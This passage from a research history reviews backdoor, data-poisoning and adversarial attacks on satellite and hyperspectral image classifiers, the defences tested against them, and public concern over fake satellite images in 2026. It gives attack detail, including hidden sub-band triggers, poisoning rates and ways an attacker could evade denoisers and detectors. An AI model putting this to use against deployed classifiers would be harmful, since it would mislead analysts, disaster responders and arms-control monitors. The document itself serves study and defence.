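A trigger can also be hidden in some bands of a multispectral image, because an analyst usually looks at three bands at a time. Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, tested this on the 13 bands of EuroSAT. They pasted a square into the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images from each class and labelled those images "river". When the square was in all 13 bands, the attack had a 100% success rate even at 2 × 2 pixels, a thousandth of the image. Accuracy on clean images was 93%, the same as without the attack.

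They then identified the six bands that mattered most for recognising rivers, using a method that shows which parts of an image influence a network. The six included red, green and blue. Triggers in only these six bands, or in only the other seven, also succeeded almost every time. A trigger in the other seven wouldn't appear in an ordinary colour picture.

Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger occupies every band. In one example with a trigger in the six important bands, it could reproduce the effect only with a large pattern, much like the one it found for a clean network, so it did not detect the backdoor. Islam and colleagues also tried to repair the network by adding the patterns Neural Cleanse found to clean images with correct labels and retraining on them. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked afterwards, over nine trigger sizes from 2 × 2 to 10 × 10. It also shows the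 results of STRIP, which disturbs an incoming image in several ways and flags it as suspicious if the label never changes.

| Bands with the trigger | Success after Neural Cleanse repair | Trigger sizes STRIP detected |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 10% to 100% | 6 of 9 |
| The 7 less important | 10% to 54% | 5 of 9 |
| The 6 important | 14% to 100% | 3 of 9 |

Neural Cleanse weakened every backdoor in the seven less important bands, so the abstract overstates the results when it claims that no method could defend against the sub-band attack. The claim is closer to the truth for the six important bands, where the backdoor still worked at least 72% of the time for every size except the smallest.

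Another possible remedy is to retrain the network on images known to be clean. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that a small amount of trusted data greatly weakened backdoors in networks for ordinary images, even when the defender knew nothing about the trigger. But Islam and colleagues found that fine-pruning, which removes the parts of a network that contribute least to its normal work and then retrains the rest, failed for every trigger size. Retraining on clean data may therefore help, but an operator can't assume that it has removed a backdoor.

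In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) present a newer defence for ordinary images that retrains the network and penalises shifts in its internal features towards the trigger. They designed it to work on many kinds of trigger, including everyday objects, but it would need testing on multispectral data, where a trigger can be confined to a few bands.

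### When the attacker cannot change the labels

All the attacks on overhead imagery described above changed both the images and their labels. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) calls these dirty-label attacks, as opposed to clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label. An attacker who lays a pattern on the ground and waits for a satellite to photograph it could carry out only a clean-label attack, because someone else labels the image.

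Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, simulated an attacker who plants triggers in training images. They used images of Shanghai from SpaceNet, a public collection with building outlines, and trained a network to decide whether an image contained a building. They pasted patches only into training images without buildings and left the labels unchanged, hoping the network would associate the patch with "no building". They then placed patches on roofs in the test images to see whether the network would miss the buildings.

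The attack was very weak. With 1%, 10%, 15% or 30% of the training data poisoned, accuracy on clean images stayed between 95% and 98% of its original level. Accuracy on images with patched roofs was between 96% and 101% of that level in seven of the eight tests. In the eighth it was 89%, a fall from roughly 93% to 83%. This test used the lowest poisoning rate, and the same kind of patch did less damage at higher rates, so the result may be partly chance. Earlier attacks on ordinary images had succeeded 79% to 99.5% of the time, but Lanier and colleagues note that those attackers had full control of the training data.

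They suggest several reasons for the failure. The network may not have been accurate enough, or the patch may have varied too much between images. The network may also have ignored the patch because the absence of buildings already explained the label. The gradient formula supports this last explanation. If the network gives an empty field a 95% probability of "no building", the gradient is only −0.05, about a twentieth the size of the gradient from the mislabelled golf course, so training does little to make the network use the patch. The experiment tested only one classification task and two ways of making patches, so a better clean-label attack may exist, but it shows how much earlier results depended on changing labels.

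### How poisoned data could reach a classifier

Overhead images are expensive to label, so developers often reuse public datasets. Anyone who publishes or alters one of these datasets controls both its images and its labels. Someone who only contributes images to an archive can change the images but not the labels, which is the situation Lanier and colleagues simulated. A labelling contractor can change labels but perhaps not pixels, and could use something already in the scenes as the trigger, for instance by labelling every picture that contains a blue roof "farmland".

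A company hired to train the network has the most control. Islam and colleagues argue that small companies and local governments may outsource training because they lack the computers for it. A backdoored network would still pass if the customer tested it on private images, because its accuracy on clean images is normal. Reusing pretrained weights carries a similar risk.

A single dishonest labeller may not handle enough images to poison a large collection. The 642 people who drew boxes for the Functional Map of the World averaged about 1,600 images each, or 0.16% of the total, while the successful attacks by Dräger, Islam and their colleagues poisoned 10% or 30%. An attacker interested in only one class might need fewer images. Small datasets offer less protection, since 10% of a 1,050-image UC Merced training set is only 105 images.

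The attacker must also get the trigger into a later image, either by editing the file or by placing an object on the ground. Outdoors, a simple trigger has an advantage over the finely patterned patches of 2018 because it has no pattern to blur. At UC Merced's scale, a white square 25 pixels wide corresponds to a plain sheet about 7.5 m across. But the square was always the same size and in the same corner of the poisoned training images, and a person on the ground can't control where a program will cut the satellite image. Xu and colleagues list light, shadow and distortion as further difficulties and regard physical triggers for overhead images as an open question.

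## Defences and how well they hold, 2020 to 2026

Defences against backdoors search the training images or the trained network for a hidden trigger. Adversarial examples have no trigger, so scene classifiers need other defences against them. Researchers have trained networks on adversarial examples, cleaned images before classifying them, and built detectors that flag altered images.

The standard objection to any new defence is that attackers will learn about it. Testing a defence only on old adversarial examples shows only whether it stops attacks that were not designed to defeat it. In an adaptive test, researchers compute a new attack against the classifier and its defence together. Carlini and colleagues made this a basic requirement in their 2019 guide to testing, but several defences for overhead images have not yet met it.

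### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the network itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner part finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most within the attacker's budget. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss E over all labelled images, as in ordinary training, but uses the attacked versions of those images.

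In practice the two parts alternate. The program takes a batch of labelled images and attacks each one using the network's current weights, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, measured against their correct labels. The next batch needs new perturbations because the network has changed and the old ones may no longer fool it. With five attack steps, each batch takes six gradient computations instead of one, so training takes about six times as long.

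Xu, Du and Zhang (2021), in *Assessing the Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, were the first to try adversarial training on overhead scenes. According to a later review by Xu and colleagues, it made deep networks much more resistant. However, the tests used only the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), so the gains may not carry over to stronger attacks.

### A harder test on hyperspectral images

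Four years later another group put the same method through stronger attacks, though on hyperspectral images, where the classifier labels pixels instead of scenes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, compared it with standard adversarial training. Xu, Du and Zhang's version first trains the network on clean images and then minimises the loss on clean and attacked images together:

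L(θ, x′, y) + L(θ, x, y)

where x′ is the attacked version of x. The standard version uses only the first term and skips the clean pretraining. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network trained each way, on clean images, under PGD with 50 steps and under AutoAttack. The budget was 8/255. AutoAttack needed too much memory to run on the Salinas images.

| Images | Standard: clean | Standard: PGD | Standard: AutoAttack | Variant: clean | Variant: PGD | Variant: AutoAttack |
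|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia University | 97.1% | 75.3% | 72.9% | 86.8% | 28.8% | 25.2% |
| Salinas | 87.2% | 86.4% | – | 99.6% | 62.9% | – |
| Houston | 92.5% | 34.2% | 27.5% | 95.8% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Washington DC | 88.1% | 77.9% | 77.8% | 94.3% | 40.0% | 36.9% |

Standard training was far more robust on all four image sets, while the variant was more accurate on clean images in three of them. Zhang and colleagues think the variant makes the network overconfident on clean images. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of their improved methods also adds the losses on clean and attacked images, and they report that it makes networks more robust. Clean pretraining seems to reduce robustness more than the combined loss does. On Pavia University, pretraining alone cut accuracy under PGD from 75.3% to 37.0%, while the combined loss alone cut it to 63.2%.

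In the same experiment, when Zhang and colleagues trained the network against FGSM instead of the stronger five-step PGD, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 72.9% to 58.1% on Pavia University and from 27.5% to 14.2% on Houston.

Measured robustness depends just as much on the choice of attack. The standard network for Houston kept 83.9% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 27.5% under AutoAttack, so testing with Carlini–Wagner alone would have made it look well protected. The standard objection that an attack ignores the defence does not apply to these tests, because adversarial training stores its protection in the weights, and a white-box attacker computes gradients from those weights.

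### Uneven protection

Overall accuracy can stay high even when a defence hardly protects one class. If a class makes up 5% of the pixels, the network could mislabel all of them and lose only five percentage points of overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that the network's wrong labels after adversarial training were concentrated in one class. On Pavia University, the network mislabelled many kinds of ground as meadow, most often bare soil. On Salinas, it labelled most of the misclassified pixels as untrained grapevines.

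To find out why, they compared the classes' average spectra. They treated each spectrum as a vector and measured the angle between two of them:

angle = arccos( a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) )

The angle between two spectra measures how much their shapes differ, regardless of brightness. The attack reduced the average angle between meadow and the other classes from 65.0° to 49.9°, and between bare soil and the other classes from 70.7° to 54.2°. The classes looked more alike as a result, and bare soil began to resemble vegetation.

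The remedy gives more weight to classes with small angles, rare classes and classes that attracted more of the previous round's errors. On Houston, it raised accuracy under PGD from 34.2% to 52.0%, but under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, only from 27.5% to 31.6%. The gain held up better on Washington DC, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 77.8% to 89.5%.

This pattern didn't appear in EuroSAT and SAT-4, two sets of ordinary satellite images, where errors were spread more evenly across classes. Scene classifiers may therefore not have this problem, but an operator would still have to check each important class separately, because a network could have a respectable average even if it did well on forests and badly on airports.

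Some researchers have changed the network's design instead. SACNet, a hyperspectral classifier that Xu, Du and Zhang also developed, uses attention to connect each pixel with the rest of the image, so a local change has less influence. On Pavia University it kept 65.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ordinary training and 71.5% with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues tested six such designs on four image sets, and adversarial training improved accuracy under PGD in all 24 combinations, but it did not make up for a weak design. On Pavia University, the accuracy under PGD of a network called SSFCN rose only from 13.5% to 23.4%.

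### The cost on clean images, and training without labels

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, which make up nearly all of what a working classifier receives. It also needs labelled images, which are scarce in this field. Researchers have tried to address both problems with unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues' review describes one method that adds them through self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the images themselves, and another in which a generator network learns to produce the perturbations.

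Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification*, treated clean and attacked images as if they came from two different sources. They trained their network with labels for the clean images only. A second network learns to classify the first network's features as clean or attacked, while the first learns to produce features that make this difficult. If the first network succeeds, what it has learned about clean images should also apply to attacked ones. Another part of the system trains the first network to keep as much information about the image as possible in its features.

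On RSSCN7, a set of 2,800 images in seven classes, ordinary adversarial training reached 79.8% accuracy on clean images and 75.4% on attacked ones, while the new method reached 86.2% and 83.6%. On SIRI-WHU, which has 2,400 images in 12 classes, the new method reached 86.1% on clean images and 85.4% on attacked ones. A network with no defence reached 86.9% on clean images.

These figures probably reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence. Even the undefended network labelled 74.3% of the attacked RSSCN7 images correctly, whereas the undefended networks in the 2023 comparison labelled at most two in 5,000 correctly under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues used FGSM and PGD, but they give PGD's "iteration step" as 1. If that means one step, their PGD is little more than FGSM. They also describe making attacked images at fixed strengths, then training on one strength and testing on the others,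 a procedure that doesn't search for new errors in the finished network.

It is also unclear how much labelling the method saves. The classifier learns from the attacked images without labels, but Li and colleagues' formula for making those images needs the true label of each original. Their method may well balance clean and robust accuracy better than standard training does, but showing this would require testing the finished network against a strong attack.

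### Cleaning the image first

Retraining a classifier is expensive, and an operator who bought one may not be able to do it. *Task-Guided Denoising Network for Adversarial Defense of Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Xu, Yu and Ghamisi, 2022) therefore leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoising network in front of it. This network tries to restore the clean image from an attacked one.

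Making the two images look alike isn't enough, since an adversarial example already looks like the original. They trained T to reduce three differences at once:

L = L_app + 0.001 · L_per + L_cls

The first term, L_app, is the average difference in pixel values between the restored image and the clean one. L_per compares the features that a fixed ResNet18 classifier computes from the two images, and L_cls compares the probabilities that ResNet18 assigns to each class. If a faint remnant of the perturbation still misleads ResNet18, the last two terms stay large even when the images look identical.

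They trained T on images attacked with five-step FGSM and tested it on UAE-RS, the public set of adversarial images that Xu and Ghamisi made with a different attack. The table gives the accuracy of 16 classifiers on those images. HINet is an existing image-restoration network with the same design as T, trained on the same kind of attacked images but without guidance from a classifier.

| Classifier and images | No cleaning | JPEG compression | HINet | Task-guided network |
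|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16, UC Merced | 26.6% | 36.8% | 53.9% | 65.0% |
| Average of 16, AID | 13.8% | 22.2% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| ResNet18, UC Merced | 3.0% | 7.1% | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| ResNet18, AID | 1.3% | 7.7% | 4.6% | 24.2% |

Cleaning helped every classifier, and the added guidance raised accuracy by 11 to 14 points on average, even though T had learned from only one classifier and one kind of attack. Accuracy was still well below the roughly 90% or more that these kinds of network reach on unattacked AID images.

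The important exception is ResNet18, where the defence recovered very little even though T had been trained with a ResNet18 as its guide. Xu and Ghamisi had computed all the UAE-RS images on a ResNet18, so the test on this classifier is close to a white-box attack. The high averages come from classifiers the attacker hadn't targeted, where much of the perturbation may have done little harm and the rest may have been easier to neutralise.

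Nobody aimed an attack at the denoiser in this experiment. An attacker who had a copy of it could treat the two networks as one and look for the δ that maximises

L( f(T(x + δ)), y )

where f is the classifier. Backpropagation works through T just as it works through f, so this takes only a little more computation than an ordinary attack. The paper also gives no accuracy for clean images after cleaning. That figure matters because an operator who doesn't know which images are attacked must clean them all, and the defence against adversarial clouds did some harm to ordinary cloudy images.

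Xu and colleagues argue for cleaning images partly because an attacker can compute new examples that fool an adversarially trained network. An attacker can also compute new examples that get past a fixed denoiser. Adding random changes, such as noise or a shift in colour, makes the attacker's gradient less reliable, but the attacker can average the gradient over many such changes, as Czaja and colleagues did over many images of the same place.

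### Detecting attacked images

A detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, without recovering the right label, so that the operator can discard the image or show it to a person. One detector relies on attack selectivity, the tendency of wrong labels to fall into a few classes. According to Xu and colleagues' review, Chen's group compared a network's confidence on original and attacked images and set a separate threshold for each class.

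Suppose a network usually gives a probability of 95% to real beaches and 80% to attacked images that it mislabels as beaches. A threshold of 88% for that class would separate most of the real beaches from the attacked images. Another class might need a threshold of 70%, because the network never gives it a very high probability. These thresholds work only if attackers stop as soon as the label changes. An attacker who knows the threshold for beaches can run a few more steps until the probability reaches 95%.

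Another method uses energy, a single number computed from the network's scores before the softmax. In its usual form it is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The softmax discards information that the energy keeps. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as scores of 15, 12 and 10, but the energies are about −5 and −15 respectively. A detector can learn the usual range of energies for clean images and flag anything outside it. Xu and colleagues report that one team found a gap in energy between original and adversarial radar images. But the energy also has a gradient, so an attacker can add a loss term that keeps it in the normal range. The review doesn't mention a test of either detector against an attacker who knew how it worked.

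A detector can also be a separate network that learns to recognise altered images. Zaveri and Maiya (2026), in *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, compared 20 designs, including ordinary vision networks, networks pretrained on satellite data and vision-language models. The detectors had to tell authentic images from images changed by a generative model, images with adversarial patches and images with faint pixel changes.

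Generated images and patches were generally easier to recognise when the test images resembled the training images. Most errors were confusions between authentic images and those with the faint pixel changes that FGSM and PGD produce. The detectors also had trouble with manipulations not seen in training and with images from other sources. Zaveri and Maiya conclude that a strong benchmark score doesn't guarantee reliable screening in practice. The same limit applies to the patch detector that In-Q-Tel had tested on familiar patterns. New manipulations are also an easier test than an adaptive attack, which is designed to fool a particular detector.

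### When attacks are rare

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong in nearly all its alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one image in 10,000 has been attacked, and that a detector catches 99% of attacked images and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million images there are 100 attacked ones, of which it catches 99. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the remaining 999,900, which is 9,999 images. The share of alarms that are right is

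99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = s·p / ( s·p + f·(1 − p) )

where p is the share of images attacked, s the share of attacks caught and f the false alarm rate. If half the images were attacked, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms. Zaveri and Maiya used a balanced set, with similar numbers of each kind of image. That is a sensible way to compare detectors, but it doesn't show what an analyst would experience with real images.

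Catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct. The false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000, before half the alarms were correct. Using a second detector with the same error rates to check the first one's alarms would also raise the share to about half if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. However, detectors trained on similar images would probably make many of the same mistakes.

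A detector can be useful even if only 1% of its alarms are real attacks. From a million images, 100 of them attacked, it would flag about 10,000 and miss one attack. Checking each alarm for two minutes would take one person about 340 hours, or two months of full-time work. That might be worthwhile for images of military airfields but not for a national crop map. The true rate of attacks is unknown. If it is much lower than one in 10,000, reviewers would have to check proportionally more alarms for each attack they find.

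### Guarantees against every attack

A defence that withstands every attack it is tested on can still fail against a new one, so some researchers look for certified guarantees, which are proofs that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the label. For a linear classifier, the formula for the smallest perturbation that changes the label gives such a proof. In a deep network, the scores depend on the pixels in a much more complicated way, so exact calculations quickly become impractical.

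Randomised smoothing is a common way around this. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If σ is the strength of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, the label can't change for any perturbation whose length (ℓ2 norm) is below

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The proof covers every attack within that length, including those by people who know the defence.

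The guarantee covers only small changes to a typical scene image. If the noise has σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes a photograph very grainy, and 99% of the noisy copies agree, then r is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. Changing every value of a 256 × 256 colour image by one brightness level, the smallest change a file can store, gives a perturbation of length √196,608 / 255 ≈ 1.7, which exceeds r. Patches and clouds are usually far outside the limit too.

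All the results for overhead images in this history come from tests against particular attacks. Using AutoAttack makes such a test much more convincing, but it can't rule out a better attack.

### Several dates

Satellites return to the same places, so an operator could check a suspicious label against images from other dates. An attacker who has altered one file hasn't necessarily altered the rest. Suppose a classifier labels three dates separately and the operator takes the majority. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, at least two are wrong in

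3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases

An attacker tries to make the errors in the three images depend on one another. The 2018 patches were designed to work on several dates, and a sheet on the ground would appear in every image taken while it lay there. Someone with access to an archive could alter all three files. Voting can also hide real changes when nobody is attacking. If a field has just become a building site, the two older images will outvote the new one, although finding such changes is a main reason for taking new images.

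Many systems feed both images into one network, which marks what has changed and the type of land before and after, rather than labelling each date separately. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (August 2026) tested whether one image's part of the result is unaffected when only the other image is attacked. The team attacked six such networks on four image sets, using ten steps of PGD and a very small budget of 2/255. They measured the damage as the percentage fall in the F1 score for labelled changes.

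| Image altered | Damage to the earlier date's labels | Damage to the later date's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier only | 84% to 91% | 30% to 59% |
| Later only | 25% to 58% | 82% to 89% |
| Both | 86% to 91% | 84% to 90% |

(The ranges cover the six networks, each averaged over the four image sets.)

When an attack aimed to damage the labels for both dates but could alter only one image, the score for the unaltered image's date fell by a quarter to more than half. In another experiment, the attack could alter both images but targeted only one date's labels, and the other date's score still fell by 42% to 71%. Random noise within the same budget lowered the scores by at most 0.05%.

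Part of the damage comes from the networks' design. They keep a land label only where they detect a change, and both dates share the same change map. An attacker who disturbs that map through one image therefore removes or adds labels for the other date too. The networks also mix features from the two images before labelling either one.

A map of changes could look believable even when an attack had corrupted its labels. When the attacker altered both images, the score for finding changed areas fell by only 23% to 32%, while the score for labelling them fell by 85% to 90%. An analyst who saw change in the right places might trust a report that farmland had become forest when it had become a car park.

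The study didn't test a defence, and it doesn't rule out the simpler method of classifying the image from each date separately and then comparing the labels. With that method, an altered image can't affect the label of an unaltered one. Using images from more dates can add safety if the operator keeps them separate until the final comparison, but feeding them into one network may give the attacker another means of attack.

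### Other sensors and maps

RAND recommended combining cameras with radar, partly because a perturbation in an optical file has no effect on a separate radar image. An attacker would have to alter both images. Digital attacks on radar classifiers work well when the attacker has the weights, so the added protection comes mainly from having to break into two systems. That protection could be lost if one network combined the two images early, as some change-detection networks do with images taken on different dates.

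Both sensors must also be able to distinguish the scene classes being checked. Radar can confirm large metal structures at a port, but it may be less useful for telling a park from a golf course. The images need to be taken close together in time, or a real change on the ground will look like an attack.

Checking a classifier's labels against maps is cheaper because the maps already exist. If a classifier labels a known airport as farmland, a program can flag the contradiction without being designed to detect adversarial examples. An attacker who knows about the check and alters the image can evade it only by producing a false label that agrees with the map. However, a map can't be used to confirm anything built since its last update.

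When a classifier's labels are compared with a map, as with detectors, attacks are so rare that most alarms have other causes. If 1% of a million places had really changed since the map was made, and the classifier were right 95% of the time, the comparison would produce about 10,000 disagreements from real changes and 50,000 from ordinary mistakes. If there were also 100 attacks, they would account for about one disagreement in 600. An operator can do better by concentrating on unlikely changes, such as an airport becoming farmland, rather than common ones, such as farmland becoming housing.

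### Human review

Human analysts have an advantage over every automatic defence because perturbations too faint to see don't affect them. An analyst will still recognise an airport in the altered image. An attacker would need a patch, a cloud or a convincing forgery to mislead the analyst as well, and these are easier to notice.

The difficulty is choosing which images to check. If one image in 10,000 has been attacked, a person who checks 1,000 at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one attacked image. Checking only images with important labels, such as "airport" or "military facility", misses attacks that hide these sites, because an airport mislabelled as "farmland" joins millions of real farms that nobody plans to inspect. Checking a list of important places is safer, because an attacker can't remove a place from the list by changing an image. However, the list covers only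 known sites, so identifying new ones still depends on the classifier.

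## Why the weakness became a public concern, 2019 to 2026

Public concern dates from 2019, when a US intelligence official warned about falsified satellite scenes. Discussion since then has often mixed three kinds of deception: inputs altered to fool a classifier, fabricated images that fool people, and ordinary camouflage, decoys and jamming. A wrong label does harm when somebody acts on it. In much of the work that relies on satellite images, a person still looks at the evidence first, but that may be changing.

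### Who uses automated readings

The best-documented use is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017. Drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it, so Maven used deep networks to find and label vehicles and equipment. Pierson (2026) is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets overhead images for the US government. In *Sensing the Threat*, she credits Maven with moving analysts from scanning everything to supervising the software. MeriTalk's *NGA Launches New AI Accreditation Pilot* describes NGA as overseeing the development of Maven's AI. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), military and intelligence agencies were widely using the Maven Smart System by May 2026.

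Maven mainly finds objects rather than labelling whole scenes, but a wrong label could still hide a missile launcher or put a civilian lorry on a target list. Pierson notes that an analyst often needs to know only that a vehicle is a tank, while someone choosing targets may have to tell a T-72 from a T-90.

The main safeguard is the analyst, who is personally responsible for the judgement. Pierson reports that American analysts still do most of the searching by hand and treat the software's output as advice. She says that in Israel, software searches first and people examine what it flags, while Chinese forces rely less on analysts and connect automated detection to their command systems. Her evidence on Israel and China comes largely from open sources.

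Private companies also publish automated readings of satellite images. MizarVision, a Chinese company, buys images from non-US suppliers, processes them with AI and posts information about military deployments on social media. Asia Times reports that the US government can stop American companies from releasing images of a place during a sensitive operation, but cannot stop MizarVision. A mistaken label could therefore reach the public before any government analyst sees it.

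In arms control, the evidence for automation is thinner. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, recalls that open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021, each able to hold a missile with several warheads. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) discusses using AI to process more of the information from monitoring. He (2025), in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, still described "growing interest" in combining AI with satellite monitoring, which suggests that the practice was not yet routine.

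If a classifier labelled a silo field as an ordinary building site, a build-up could go unnoticed. A false report of silos would probably do less damage, because a government would want its own analysts to examine the images before accusing another state. Even a state that keeps to an agreement may have reason to deceive the monitors, since information that proves compliance can also help a rival to spy.

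Salkield and colleagues showed that an attacker could add false fires to a worldwide fire map already used in disaster response. A false fire might send a crew to the wrong place, and a missing one might delay an evacuation. Xu and colleagues also list research on neural networks that detect landslides and refugee camps. People on the ground can usually correct such errors, but their reports are hardest to get after a disaster has cut roads and telephones, when responders most need satellite images.

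Pierson lists farm monitoring and urban mapping among the tasks that computer vision already does on a planetary scale. One mislabelled field barely changes a national harvest estimate, but it would matter more if a subsidy or insurance payment depended on the label, because the owner would then have a reason to cheat. An inspector could settle most disputes by visiting the field, if somebody questioned the label before the harvest.

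### The missing bridge and the invented city

In March 2019 Todd Myers, the automation lead in NGA's technology office, told a conference that China was already using generative adversarial networks to manipulate satellite scenes. *The Newest AI-Enabled Weapon* (Tucker, 2019) described this as a way to trick computers into seeing objects that weren't there. According to ExecutiveGov's *NGA's Todd Myers*, these objects included bridges, and Myers worried that military planners would train their forces using an altered scene.

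A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. In the original form, training looks for

min over G, max over D of E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

where x is a real image and E is an average. The discriminator adjusts its weights to give real images a high probability and generated ones a low one. The generator adjusts its own to raise the probability that the discriminator gives to its images. As the two improve together, the generated images become harder to tell from real ones.

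The word "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples. If a GAN draws a convincing bridge across a river, a classifier that reports a bridge has classified the picture correctly, as a person would. Myers's scenario is therefore a fabricated image, even though he spoke of deceiving computers. Adversarial training wouldn't help against it, since a network trained to ignore faint perturbations would still report the bridge, but comparing the picture with one from another satellite would help. The claim about China is one official's assertion and doesn't establish that anyone had fooled a working system.

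Two years later, newspapers and technology sites covered "Deep Fake Geography", a study led by Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington. OnGeo Intelligence's *When Satellite Images Lie* describes how Zhao's team used GANs to blend features of real cities into pictures of places that don't exist. The Verge's *Deepfake satellite imagery poses a not-so-distant threat, warn geographers* suggested that such fakes might work because people tend to trust satellite images, given how expensive they are to make. Zhao's study made a wide audience aware of fake satellite images, but it is about fabrication and offers little evidence about how easily someone can fool a scene classifier.

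### From research journals to a policy magazine

Xu and colleagues wrote in their 2022 review of AI security in remote sensing that adversarial attacks had raised "public concerns" and that researchers urgently needed defences. They made the remark about public concerns in passing, and it is better evidence of worry among specialists than among the public. geoLab, the William & Mary group behind the early backdoor experiments, has similarly argued that models used to interpret satellite images are critical to national security, while little is known about how well they resist attack.

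Press coverage could overstate the research. The Debrief's *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning for Remote Sensing Expose AI's "Blind Spot"* reported on the benchmark by Mei and colleagues and said that physical manipulation can be just as effective as digital. But in RAND's field test, printed patches had been far less effective than the same kind of patch added to an image file.

In 2025, Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, presented the subject to people who work on nuclear weapons, at a scientific conference on the treaty that bans nuclear tests. Her analysis has four threat scenarios. Data poisoning corrupts the training images, and model evasion covers adversarial examples. In data inference, an attacker studies a model to learn about its training images, which might reveal what sites an agency has been watching. In model extraction, the attacker copies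 the model, usually by sending it many queries. The copy would also be a very good surrogate, which would solve one of the main problems in a black-box attack.

He proposes six defences. Three concern the technology: control over access to data and models, more robust systems, and better monitoring by the satellites. The other three are training for the people involved, more adaptable risk management, and plans for continuing after an attack succeeds. Such plans don't depend on any other defence working, which is sensible given how poorly most defences for scene classifiers have performed.

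In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine best known for its writing on nuclear risk, published He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026). Her sources range from the patches that Czaja and colleagues simulated in 2018 to reports of electromagnetic interference over Crimea in 2023. Unlike the patches, interference spoils the image for people as well as for software. The four threats she analyses are scenarios, so they show what an attacker might try but not how often anyone has tried it.

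*Year Ahead 2026*, a legal commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, separates data poisoning from attacks that change an algorithm and from adversarial inputs, which it says "can be thought of just as camouflage". The comparison works for a patch laid on a roof, which changes what the camera records as camouflage does, but not for a faint perturbation in an image file, which hides nothing from a person.

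### The false images of 2026

The incidents that made news in 2026 involved altered or generated images aimed at human viewers. The first three cases below come from SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, and the fourth from NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

| When | What the image appeared to show | What it was | Kind of deception |
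|---|---|---|---|
| After an attack on 29 January | Smoke and fire at the airport in Niamey, Niger | A different airport, with smoke and fire added by AI | Fabricated image |
| 28 February | A ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base, in colour | According to the satellite company Vantor, its own black-and-white image with colour added by AI | Real image altered |
| During the US strikes on Iran | A destroyed US radar base in Qatar | A Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain, altered with AI | Fabricated image |
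| July | Several fires on and near Kharg Island, Iran | A demonstration that NPR made and labelled as AI-generated | Fabricated image, with no intent to deceive |

The Konarak case is the mildest of the three published fakes. The colours were false, but a real satellite took the underlying picture on the day in question. In the Qatar case, which appeared in the newspaper Tehran Times, both the damage and the place were false.

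People exposed these images mainly by comparing them with others. Vantor had photographed the airport in Niamey on the same day, and its staff could see that the features on the ground didn't match. The colours showed that the Konarak image was fake, because WorldView-1, the satellite that took the original, records only in black and white. AFP's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US Iran war disinformation* reported that Vantor's images also helped expose other fakes from the war. When an image is labelled with a satellite and a time, anyone can also use public orbital data to check whether the satellite was in the right place.

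Such checks work best for places that many satellites photograph, and a fake can spread for hours before anyone publishes the real image. The known cases include only the fakes that somebody caught. Frank Backes, who heads an industry group that shares information about threats to space systems, told SpaceNews that falsified satellite images have not become common. Zhao expects fakes to become easier to make. He thinks methods that look for visual or statistical flaws will become less reliable, and that users will have to rely more on records of where an image came from.

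Google made fake satellite images even easier to generate on 30 July 2026, when it added a feature to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place, type a description and receive an invented image, as Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* recounts. It withdrew the feature the next day, after people had shared screenshots that appeared to break its rules. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quotes the company's defence that the images carried a watermark and did not appear to other users in the main version of Google Earth. That would have kept false images out of the main map, but users could still have posted them elsewhere.

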